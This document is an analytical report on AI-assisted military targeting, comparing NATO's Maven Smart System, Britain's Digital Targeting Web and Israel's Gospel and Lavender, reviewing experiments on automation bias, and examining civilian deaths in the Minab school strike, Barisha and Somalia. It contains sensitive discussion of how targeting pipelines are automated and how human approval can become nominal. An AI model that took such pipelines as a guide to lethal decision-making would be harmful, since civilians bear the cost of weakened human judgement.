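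Detecting the movement is easier than working out its purpose. The division is based in Pskov, a short drive from the Estonian border, and it could be leaving its barracks for an exercise, to put pressure on Estonia or to invade. A satellite image of the column might look the same in all three cases. Commanders would see the warning on the same platform that offers them targets, so they could see an ambiguous movement alongside the means of attacking it. But an early and accurate warning would also give NATO time to reinforce Estonia, which might deter an attack without anyone firing.

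NATO acts by consensus, so all 32 member governments would have to agree before an alert from MSS NATO led to a collective attack, although any member can defend itself without waiting for the others. That process is slow and political, which makes a collective attack based on a software warning unlikely. A national army has a shorter chain of command. Poland signed a contract for Maven in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). France and Germany have opted out, according to *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (Fox and Lion, 2026), and France has built its own system, Arcadia.

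Little public evidence shows how well MSS NATO would analyse a real crisis. NATO tested it during the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026. According to the German general who commands the exercise centre, it automated "scripting and opposition forces responses", meaning that it helped to produce the events of the exercise and the moves of an imaginary enemy. This is useful for training headquarters staff, but it does not show that the system can interpret a real enemy's actions.

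### Britain

Britain's main programme is the Digital Targeting Web, which RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain’s Digital Targeting Web* calls a "broad conceptual framing" that brings separate targeting capabilities together. The army's part, Project Asgard, helps soldiers find and attack distant targets and had a prototype in Estonia in 2025. The navy and air force are contributing their own networks. Britain has also agreed a partnership with Palantir worth up to £1.5 billion, which covers AI for decision-making and targeting.

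POST, the British parliament's science and technology office, gives a hypothetical example of how the web would work. A ground radar detects what may be an enemy tank. The network alerts a commander to a nearby reconnaissance drone, the drone confirms the tank's position, and the software matches the tank to the best weapon within reach. POST describes the web as decision support for human operators, but the example does not mention anyone approving the shot.

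The government promised to deliver a basic version in 2026 and the full web in 2027. It announced £1 billion for the work in 2025, and the defence investment plan of 2026 lists £1.8 billion for the web and more than £5 billion for military AI systems, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). But the web depends on a separate programme for shared data services, which is behind schedule. In August 2026 Tollast and colleagues still described the web as in its early stages, and found that military practitioners disagreed about how it would change their jobs.

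British plans assume a war with Russia in which the enemy has far more troops. The British Army wants one brigade to be able to defeat a Russian combined arms army, a much larger formation. Tollast and colleagues note that one such army has 170 drone crews, and estimate that its headquarters alone would contain at least 40 to 45 targets. Radio receivers can locate many of these quickly, but the Russians can transmit false signals. Unless the target is remote and unpopulated, a targeting cell will also need an image or radar picture to avoid wasting a missile or killing civilians. The extra sensor may already be in use elsewhere, so checking a target can take much longer than detecting it.

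The time available before a strike varies greatly. In deliberate targeting, staff identify and study a target days or weeks ahead. Dynamic targeting covers targets that emerge during operations or within 24 hours of them. Tollast and colleagues also consider a drone that investigates a satellite's detection and sends coordinates straight to an artillery unit. This could take seconds and involve no people. One European general spoke of wanting to identify 3,000 targets a day, or about one every 29 seconds.

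British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which leaves room for interpretation. In its *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), which tells companies what the armed forces want, the UK Ministry of Defence asks for software that identifies targets automatically. One guiding principle is "Assume automation; prove trust". The ministry also requires humans to stay in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". It presumably wants humans to decide, because in the accompanying example human operators validate what the AI recommends. Read literally, however, the sentence gives the decisions to the machine, which is unfortunate in a document meant to guide engineers.

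Tollast and colleagues quote two principles from slides by the ministry's targeting staff: "automation by default, human by exception" and "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". They object that legal review adds a step and so cannot make a process faster. Some practitioners told them that strict safeguards would put British forces at a disadvantage against an enemy who ignores the rules. Computer Weekly reports that the director of Drone Wars UK fears faster targeting will kill more civilians, and that the group calls the ministry's assurances about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

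British ministers and senior officials became used to being closely involved in approving strikes during two decades of counterterrorism, when planned strikes might be weeks apart. They could not review hundreds of targets a day, so Tollast and colleagues expect that in a large war most decisions would have to pass to mid-level or even junior commanders, while ministers kept the most sensitive ones. A junior commander might then hit a headquarters or supply depot far behind the front and provoke an escalation that no minister had chosen.

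The *Challenge Book* also includes a scenario set before a war, in which an adversary gathers forces near NATO's border. British commanders must combine allied data and direct their own forces "in anticipation of escalating hostilities" while reducing "the risk of miscalculation". Another passage calls for predictive analysis to anticipate enemy movements. The ministry is thus aware that the same data could help commanders prepare for an attack or lead them to misread one, but it leaves companies to propose how to avoid the misreading.

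### How the four compare

Too little is public about Chinese systems to include them in a detailed comparison. Kahn and colleagues list China, the United States and Russia among the powers experimenting with AI decision support in their command structures to shorten the time from detection to attack. The Pentagon's 2023 report on Chinese military power describes a concept called "multi-domain precision warfare", which would use big data and AI to find weak points in an opponent's forces and strike them. The report is an American reading of Chinese plans and does not establish what Chinese units can do.

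Of the four users below, only NATO has a platform whose main reported task is to watch an enemy that has not yet attacked it. Britain's is meant to find and strike targets faster in any future war. Israel's target banks also matter before a war, but the best evidence about Gospel and Lavender comes from a war already under way.

| User and system | What the software estimates | Who approves | Time available | Is the use defensive? |
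|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: Gospel and Lavender | Whether a building is a military target, or whether a person belongs to an armed group | Officers, within limits that commanders choose | Disputed: about 20 seconds in one officer's account, but weeks or months for banked targets | Partly: the Gaza campaign answered an attack, but target banks can also serve a war that Israel starts |
| Ukraine: Delta | What Russian forces are present and where | Military commanders | Often short, because targets move | Yes, against an invasion under way, though some strikes reach deep into Russia |
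| NATO: MSS NATO | Whether Russian forces are moving in a threatening way, and what to hit if war comes | Member governments for a collective decision to fight, then commanders | Probably days or longer while troops gather, but much less once an attack begins | Yes, in its stated purpose |
| Britain: Digital Targeting Web (in development) | Where targets are and how the enemy may move next | Ministers for the most sensitive targets, commanders for most others | Days or weeks for planned strikes, under a day for new targets, and possibly seconds with full automation | Mostly: plans centre on defending NATO, but also include operations against terrorists in the Levant |

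## Do the platforms weaken human judgement?

All four of these users have people approve strikes, at least formally. Critics question how much judgement that approval still involves. They fear that reviewers have too little time to examine each target, and will trust the software too much even when they have enough time.

### How much time does each target get?

The time available depends on how many people review targets, how long they work and how many targets they handle:

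minutes per target = 60 × reviewers × hours each ÷ targets

If 20 reviewers each work 12 hours and together review 1,000 targets, each target gets an average of 14.4 minutes of one person's time. These numbers are an illustration. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, but the number of people who reviewed them is not public.

If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all have to check a target and split the 14.4 minutes equally, each has 4.8 minutes. Reviewers also spend time on targets that they reject, so if they examine four candidates for every one that they approve, they have 3.6 minutes for each candidate.

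The most senior person has the least time to consider each target. A commander who personally approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours, without sleeping, would have about 86 seconds for each, and extra analysts would not change that. The commander could delegate some decisions or approve targets in batches, but then nobody senior would look at each target.

An outsider cannot tell from the number of strikes in a day how quickly people decided on them if much of the planning came earlier, as General Caine said it did for the first day in Iran. If planners had already vetted 800 of the 1,000 targets and each took five minutes to recheck on the day, the rechecks would use 4,000 of the 14,400 minutes available, leaving 52 minutes for each of the 200 new targets. If each recheck took 15 minutes, each new target would get only 12 minutes, though the number of strikes would be the same.

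The US military does have formal procedures for this work. *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, counts them among the most established protocols in government, but urges Congress to find out whether defence leaders followed them. Vetting done early can also go out of date, as the maps used for the Minab bombing apparently had.

Reports that AI has cut decisions from hours to minutes are just as hard to interpret. Kahn and colleagues repeat one about American commanders in the Iran war, and a witness told Congress in September 2026 that the same had happened in Ukraine. If people used to spend ten minutes of a five-hour decision thinking and the rest waiting for files, software could cut the total to 15 minutes without reducing the time spent thinking. The 20 seconds that one Israeli officer described spending on each Lavender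 target is more informative, because that was the length of the review itself.

### Where does the saved time go?

The best argument that faster work need not mean hastier judgement is Drew Cukor's recollection that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data. If software cuts the data gathering in a 100-minute job from 97 minutes to 7, a commander with the same 20 reviewers can use the 90 minutes saved in several ways.

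| What the commander chooses | Targets a day | Minutes of gathering per target | Minutes of analysis per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old way, without the software | 144 | 97 | 3 |
| The same number of targets | 144 | 7 | 93 |
| Some of each | 480 | 7 | 23 |
| The same analysis of each target | 1,440 | 7 | 3 |

In the last row, the team handles ten times as many targets, the increase CSIS attributes to MSS, and spends as long thinking about each one as before. On Cukor's figures, the platform would reduce the thought given to each target only if the number of targets grew more than tenfold. Critics could reply that three minutes per target was never enough, and that if reviewers wrongly approve 5 percent of targets, the number of mistakes would rise from about 7 a day to 72.

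The calculation is not quite right to treat time spent gathering information as wasted. Walking across a building to collect a printout teaches an analyst little, but one who has to phone a listening post for a radio log may hear that the operator doubted the identification, and a fused display may omit that doubt. CSIS counts it in favour of MSS that users can check the AI's labels on the same screen. This makes checking easier but does not make anyone spend longer on it.

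Commanders seem likely to use much of the time the platforms save to make more targeting decisions. American army leaders have hoped for 1,000 decisions an hour, and a European general has spoken of 3,000 targets a day. With the same software, they could have aimed to keep the number of targets the same and think about each one for half an hour longer.

### Do people follow the software?

Automation bias can take two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, such as by approving a strike on a water tanker that the software has labelled a missile launcher. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a real launcher because the software raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is a separate failing, in which a person rejects correct advice. The same officer can show automation bias at one time and algorithm aversion at another, so evidence of one does not rule out the other.

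Kahn and colleagues give reasons why officers may be especially prone to automation bias. They are under pressure to decide quickly, they may know their own limits well enough to lean on a machine they expect to be accurate, and most have little technical training in AI. But soldiers are trained to make decisions with serious consequences, and they have a strong motive to learn when a tool fails because their lives may depend on it.

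Horowitz and Kahn first tested the general public in a 2022 survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants classified aircraft, received advice and could then change their answers, which they did more readily when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. Automation bias also followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered the survey's questions about AI correctly, so the experiment provides little evidence about experts.

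In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

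In most rounds, an adviser then offered an answer, and participants could keep their own or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been tested extensively or was still in testing, and whether its answer was right.

The cadets gave up a right answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the civilians did so in 9.0 percent. These figures understate the problem because they appear to count all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and this mistake was impossible. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the civilians 18.2 percent. On both measures, the cadets made this mistake about half as often as the civilians.

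Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This conclusion is doubtful. If the advice was right in about half of the trials, people would have rejected about 90 percent of the right advice, which is hard to believe. The cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly on their own, so the count probably includes many trials in which cadets kept a right answer because the AI agreed with it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer.

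The civilians' practice scores averaged only 52 percent, barely above chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The cadets still did better after the researchers controlled for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. This does not prove that military training made the difference, because West Point selects its students and the civilians came from nine countries.

The cadets changed their answers about as often for an AI adviser as for a human one, but nearly twice as often for an adviser that had undergone extensive testing as for one still in testing. Officers ought to behave like this, provided that what they hear about the testing is true. If a supplier exaggerated how well it had tested a system, the same habit could lead them to make mistakes.

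The experiment tested West Point cadets rather than experienced officers, and a silhouette with three features is much simpler to classify than a building full of unknown people. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. However, trusting an AI adviser might depend on it. The experiment also could not test for errors of omission, because everyone had to classify every aircraft whether or not the AI raised an alert.

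Two other aspects of the experiment may have made deference look rarer than it would be in a headquarters. Participants committed to an answer before they heard the advice, whereas an analyst using MSS often sees the yellow box first. The analysis of automation bias also left out the harder trials, in which one of the aircraft's three features was completely hidden, because participants could not check the advice by looking. A prediction of what someone will do next is more like those trials, since an analyst cannot check it against anything on the screen.

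The AI in the experiment was also wrong far more often than a useful targeting system would be. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a tool that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Better software may make users less watchful, but it also makes fewer mistakes for them to follow. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and half are wrong. If users follow 8.3 percent of the wrong ones, they make about 42 mistakes. If a better AI gets only 50 wrong and complacent users follow 60 percent of those, they make 30.

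"Black Box Warfare", a larger military study, tested a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, tending to distrust the system rather than defer to it, especially when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. The aversion fell when the system explained its recommendations, and the researchers report that people then evaluated them more thoughtfully.

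This result is hard to reconcile with the 20-second reviews reported from Gaza. A commenter on the post pointed out that the participants may have behaved differently because they were under scrutiny. They were also not working through thousands of names in the weeks after a massacre. Another commenter, summarising the paper, wrote that people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, an experiment in calmer conditions could underestimate how readily soldiers approve strikes in a war, whatever they think of the software.

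The benefit of explanations is also less certain than the abstract suggests. An explanation helps if people accept more correct recommendations without accepting more wrong ones, and a fall in aversion alone does not show that. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. Making users verify the software's output themselves worked better.

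The officers who advise on wars may think about AI differently from those who pick targets. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate senior officers. He used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a hypothetical system at once to measure how much each one matters. Lushenko reports in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) that the officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions when its use was non-lethal and precise, when humans kept some control over it and when international bodies oversaw it. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. He concludes that these findings contradict the idea that soldiers defer to machines uncritically.

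The survey shows that officers have discriminating opinions, but it measured their trust, not what they do when a machine gives them bad advice. The full headline of another Lushenko article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), adds that officers may distrust what they approve, and calls this "a serious problem". If officers will approve a system they distrust, scepticism in a survey is not much of a safeguard.

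People can also kill by mistake when they overrule correct software. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. They fired because they believed an attack was coming, so this was also a pre-emptive strike against a threat that did not exist, made despite correct data.

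The Vincennes case is a strong counterexample to the assumption that adding a human check always makes a system safer. But a single disaster cannot show how often crews are right to overrule their instruments, and histories leave out the cases in which an officer had doubts and did not fire on an airliner.

None of these findings shows whether haste makes people defer more to software, although much of the critics' case depends on the claim that it does. The West Point trials had two time limits, but Kahn and colleagues do not report separate results for them, and a difference of three seconds would be a weak test anyway. A better experiment would give officers the same cases with either two minutes or twenty to decide, and include some errors in the software's advice. Without such evidence, the claim that tired people in a hurry rely on the machine is only plausible, and the Vincennes crew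 disregarded what their system showed.

### When is approval a real decision?

Governments often answer these worries by promising to keep a "human in the loop". The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* explains that such a system can apply force only when a human authorises it. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a supervisor watches and can override it. The same article calls the debate about human control "overwhelmingly normative rather than empirical", meaning that people argue more about how much control there should be than about how much there is. Requiring a human to authorise force does not ensure that the person can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

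The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US Congress took up this problem on 16 September 2026, in its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She questioned whether a person who supervises several AI systems can notice a wrong recommendation and intervene before it does harm. She said the person often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge it.

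Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that a faster targeting cycle makes it hard to determine afterwards whether anyone exercised meaningful judgement before a strike. Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to ask not only how autonomous a system is, but also whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions.

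The five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None was a serving commander or a Palantir employee, and they mostly offered informed argument, not measurements of how American headquarters approve strikes. But Mysyshyn's three requirements are a sensible test, and what each would involve can be spelled out fairly exactly.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives an example in which human review works. Software flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a security officer looks at the video, sees that he has no weapon, and does nothing. The officer can catch the error because the video shows whether the man is armed. If the software had instead predicted that he would attack someone next week, the video could not have shown whether the prediction was right.

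An approver therefore needs to see the evidence behind a label, how old that evidence is and what other explanations would fit. It also helps to know when the software tends to fail, like the soldiers who noticed that bad weather interfered with an algorithm. Wood and Rebera warn that such knowledge is difficult to keep up to date. Even the developers of a large machine-learning model may be unable to trace how it reached an answer. They may also retrain it within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the old version, so an officer who has learned one version's weaknesses may be working with another.

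Three members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require commanders, at a minimum, to verify AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This is a good rule, but it would be hard to apply to a fused picture. AI does not produce a drone video, but if software chose that video out of a thousand because it seemed to show a launcher, a person who sees only that video is not making a fully independent check. A second officer who approves the target after looking at the same map is not making one either.

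The approver needs enough time to resolve the most important doubt, which may mean waiting for a drone to fly past again, so no fixed number of minutes is always enough. An approver who has 15 minutes but cannot ask for another look may have less real control than one who has five minutes and can. Wood and Rebera give high-frequency trading as an extreme case, where computers buy and sell shares faster than any human could intervene.

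They also suggest treating judgement as a resource that can run out. If they are right, limiting how many decisions a person makes in a shift could matter as much as the time allowed for each. The last target of a 12-hour day probably gets worse attention than the first, a difference that the average of 14.4 minutes per target does not capture.

The approver needs the authority to reject or delay a recommendation without asking permission or damaging their career. Small details of procedure can undermine this. If a rejection requires a written explanation and an approval requires one click, tired people will probably approve more. Lushenko notes that commanders set the culture in which their subordinates adopt AI, and that people sometimes trust a system because they have watched others use it. A lieutenant who sees a colonel accept every recommendation may therefore come to trust the system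 too.

Orders can also determine the result. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote them. Better training for reviewers would not help much in that case, or if commanders fix the limits in advance, as they reportedly did with Lavender, and leave reviewers little to decide.

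A person who has all three must still judge more than whether the label is right. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes armed forces using AI to help select targets, choose the type of force and weigh up likely civilian harm. The West Point experiment tested only something like target selection. Wood and Rebera add that a system may correctly identify an enemy soldier whom the law allows an army to kill, but miss reasons for sparing him. For example, he might be washing in a river far from the fighting, and his death would make no difference to the battle. An accurate label does not help anyone decide whether to spare him, and a busy queue of targets discourages people from considering it.

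Wood and Rebera think that machines cannot supply this kind of judgement because nobody can reduce it to rules. If people could, they argue, somebody would probably have programmed it already. This is a weak argument, since machine learning has produced many abilities that nobody knew how to write down as rules. They also give a better reason to keep the decision with a person, which is that a human can bear moral responsibility for it. But an officer who had 20 seconds to decide and no access to the evidence can hardly bear much of that responsibility.

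Official standards leave most of this open. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the witnesses were worried about an earlier stage, when software influences which targets reach a person. Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", though Lushenko observes that people often use the two terms interchangeably and that it is unclear how best to measure either. Some critics no longer seek to fix the approval process. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on companies and governments to stop supplying AI for the targeting cycle.

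Human judgement is difficult but possible to measure. The share of recommendations that reviewers reject is a poor measure on its own, because a low share could mean either that the software is very accurate or that nobody is checking its recommendations. An armed force could learn more by inserting known errors into the queue during exercises and counting how many the reviewers catch. Repeating the test with less time for each target would provide some of the missing evidence about the effects of haste.

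For real strikes, somebody has to record the decision as it is made. Chapa told the hearing that relatively small changes in inputs can substantially change the outputs of statistical AI, and that it may be difficult to reconstruct afterwards how a complex system produced a recommendation. A useful log would therefore store what the reviewer saw as well as what the reviewer decided. If it showed that someone had opened the drone video, noticed that it was two days old and sent for another, that would be good evidence of a real decision. A thousand approvals at 20-second intervals, with none of the videos opened, would be good evidence that the reviewer was not making real decisions.

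## Has AI-assisted targeting led to more or fewer civilian deaths?

A careful reviewer with plenty of time can still approve the wrong target if the records on the screen are out of date. That is apparently how the United States came to bomb a primary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war. The strike is the best-documented case of civilian harm in a campaign that used the Maven Smart System, but one strike cannot show whether AI-assisted targeting kills more civilians overall. The total depends on two quantities:

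civilian deaths = number of strikes × average civilian deaths per strike

A platform may reduce civilian deaths per strike while increasing the total. If it halves the deaths per strike but commanders carry out three times as many strikes, 50 percent more civilians die. Defenders and critics can therefore both be right about the same war, because defenders mostly talk about precision and critics mostly talk about total deaths.

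### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, a city in south-eastern Iran, stood in the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's military. Its building once belonged to the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single site, and images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The building was openly used as a school. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes bright murals on the wall between it and the base.

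In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the official database the US military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The official database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

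The Decoder also repeats a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence had already stood for about three years. A close look at the imagery should then have raised doubts, so its age would explain less than it seems to.

Three sources told CNN that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored the alerts for "expediency". The New Arab, which relays this, does not identify the platform as MSS. It is also unclear whether any alert concerned the Minab entry, though the sources said that ignoring the warnings contributed directly to the strike. American doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that nobody outside the military knows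 whether Central Command carried it out.

Saturday 28 February was a school day in Iran. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that news of bombs falling on Tehran arrived at around 9:40 a.m. and that teachers began phoning parents to collect their children. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, quotes a teacher who was standing in the schoolyard when the first missile hit at about 11:16. A second hit less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff had moved some pupils to a prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit there too.

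Airwars has named 157 people who died, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and its upper estimate is 168 deaths. Iranian state media reported about 150 deaths by the day after the strike and 168 soon afterwards. On 9 April the county prosecutor lowered the official toll to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child. The New Arab cites state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers, probably mistaking the early total for a count of children, and Vision of Humanity gives a total of 175. The Airwars count is the most reliable because its researchers matched names against independent sources.

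The New York Times (2026) reported that by 11 March military investigators had preliminarily found that an American Tomahawk missile hit the school. President Trump blamed Iran and still told reporters in late June, "I don't think it was us."

### Why did the United States hit a school?

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gave the first detailed explanation, drawing on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the base was a deliberate target, which had probably come from a list the military had compiled over decades. Analysts had overlooked the changes in satellite images, and had either missed the public information about the school or failed to enter it. AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. A government official quoted by The Intercept (2026) that month called the strike "colossal negligence".

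If this is right, the speed of the campaign did not cause the original error, because the entry would have been wrong even if the war had been planned slowly. But reviewers normally check a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day. If reviewers were short of time, they would have been less likely to catch the error at that last check.

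Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, since an internet search could have found the school. That is plausible but untested, because nobody had asked the software to do the job that people got wrong.

Reports in June and July put more emphasis on how the military stores information. The analyst had done the job properly in 2019, but the correction had no effect. An American official told the Associated Press that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school, and that this revealed possible "systematic shortfalls" in analysis and review. Another hour would have helped the final approver only if they had used it to check sources outside the database.

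The disconnected databases are a problem for defenders of the platforms, because the main reason to buy such software is to join separate records. MSS combines many sources, but the people who needed the relevant note never received it.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that investigators cited outdated intelligence and imagery, staff cuts, and overreliance on AI. The article summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September, for which officials described the Pentagon's unreleased review. Erfan's newsletter openly opposes the Trump administration, and the article's headline is more sweeping than the findings it reports.

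The cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The Intercept (2026) reported in July that a related Pentagon office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, had shrunk from 40 staff to nine. Wes Bryant, who used to work there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the office's work on updating "no-strike lists" of protected places such as schools and hospitals. But he said the list was already well known to be out of date when he worked at the Pentagon, so the cuts did not create the problem, though they removed people who might have caught it in this case.

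Erfan reports that Maven condensed hours of staff work on target lists into minutes, and that some Central Command personnel expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. If they took the lack of an alert as a sign that the entry was sound, they showed the kind of automation bias that leads people to overlook a problem.

CNN's sources described nearly the opposite failure, saying that software issued warnings and people disregarded them. Both accounts could be true if the warnings came from a different program or reached officials who were not relying on Maven. The two failures need different remedies, because better alerts would help people who were waiting for a warning but would not stop a commander from ignoring one.

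Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that human reviewers missed. Adding them was not necessarily an admission that the old version caused a disaster, but it makes it harder to argue that targeting platforms have no role in finding bad intelligence.

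Only the review could show how much each failure contributed. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays CNN's report that investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. By early July, military leaders had not ordered the broader intelligence assessment that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. One source said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when such an assessment contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July. In September the Pentagon said the incident was still under investigation, but officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. It appears to have remained unpublished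 in early December.

On the available evidence, the platform did not create the error, which was years old. But the pace it made possible and the trust some staff placed in it probably left fewer chances to correct the error.

### Barisha and Somalia

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, Maven's AI detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying Barakat, a 35-year-old farm labourer, and two friends home from an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

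The AI's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book on Maven. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The commander could not learn from it whether the people inside meant to interfere with the raid. If nobody had noticed the vehicle, it would probably have driven past, so better detection may have led directly to these deaths. If it had been carrying fighters, the same detection might have saved American soldiers.

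Shabibi also tried to measure Maven's effect in Somalia, where the United States had been attacking the Islamist group al-Shabaab. According to Manson, Maven arrived there in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in the country since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives Shabibi's figures, which can be used to calculate the deaths per strike.

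| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

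The evidence that individual strikes became more harmful is fairly weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a gap this large would appear about one time in five even if the underlying risk had not changed. The increase in the number of strikes is far too large to be chance, but the presence of AI alone does not explain it.

Looser rules on strikes are an obvious alternative explanation for the pattern in the table, since they would be expected to produce both more strikes and more deaths per strike. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The White House would not explicitly confirm or deny this. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*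 found that the military roughly tripled its annual strikes there after Trump took office. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used private contractors more.

The comparison's "before" period also mixes strikes under the strict rules with strikes under the looser ones, which took effect about nine months before Maven arrived. Separate figures for the months before March 2017, the months from March to December, and the two years afterwards would be more informative. If deaths per strike jumped in March, the looser rules would be the more likely cause, whereas a jump in December would strengthen the case against Maven.

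No one outside the military knows how many of the 153 strikes used Maven. At that time the programme did little more than detect objects in drone video. Manson reports that Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 percent. But developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of video from Somalia, so they may have worked better there.

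The death counts are also uncertain. The study's two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 for the whole campaign since 2007, but it counts only incidents that American forces have confirmed or for which Airwars considers the reporting fair, so the study probably includes some less certain reports. American forces have confirmed only five deaths, and The Intercept quoted experts who feared that relaxed standards lead officials to count more dead civilians as combatants.

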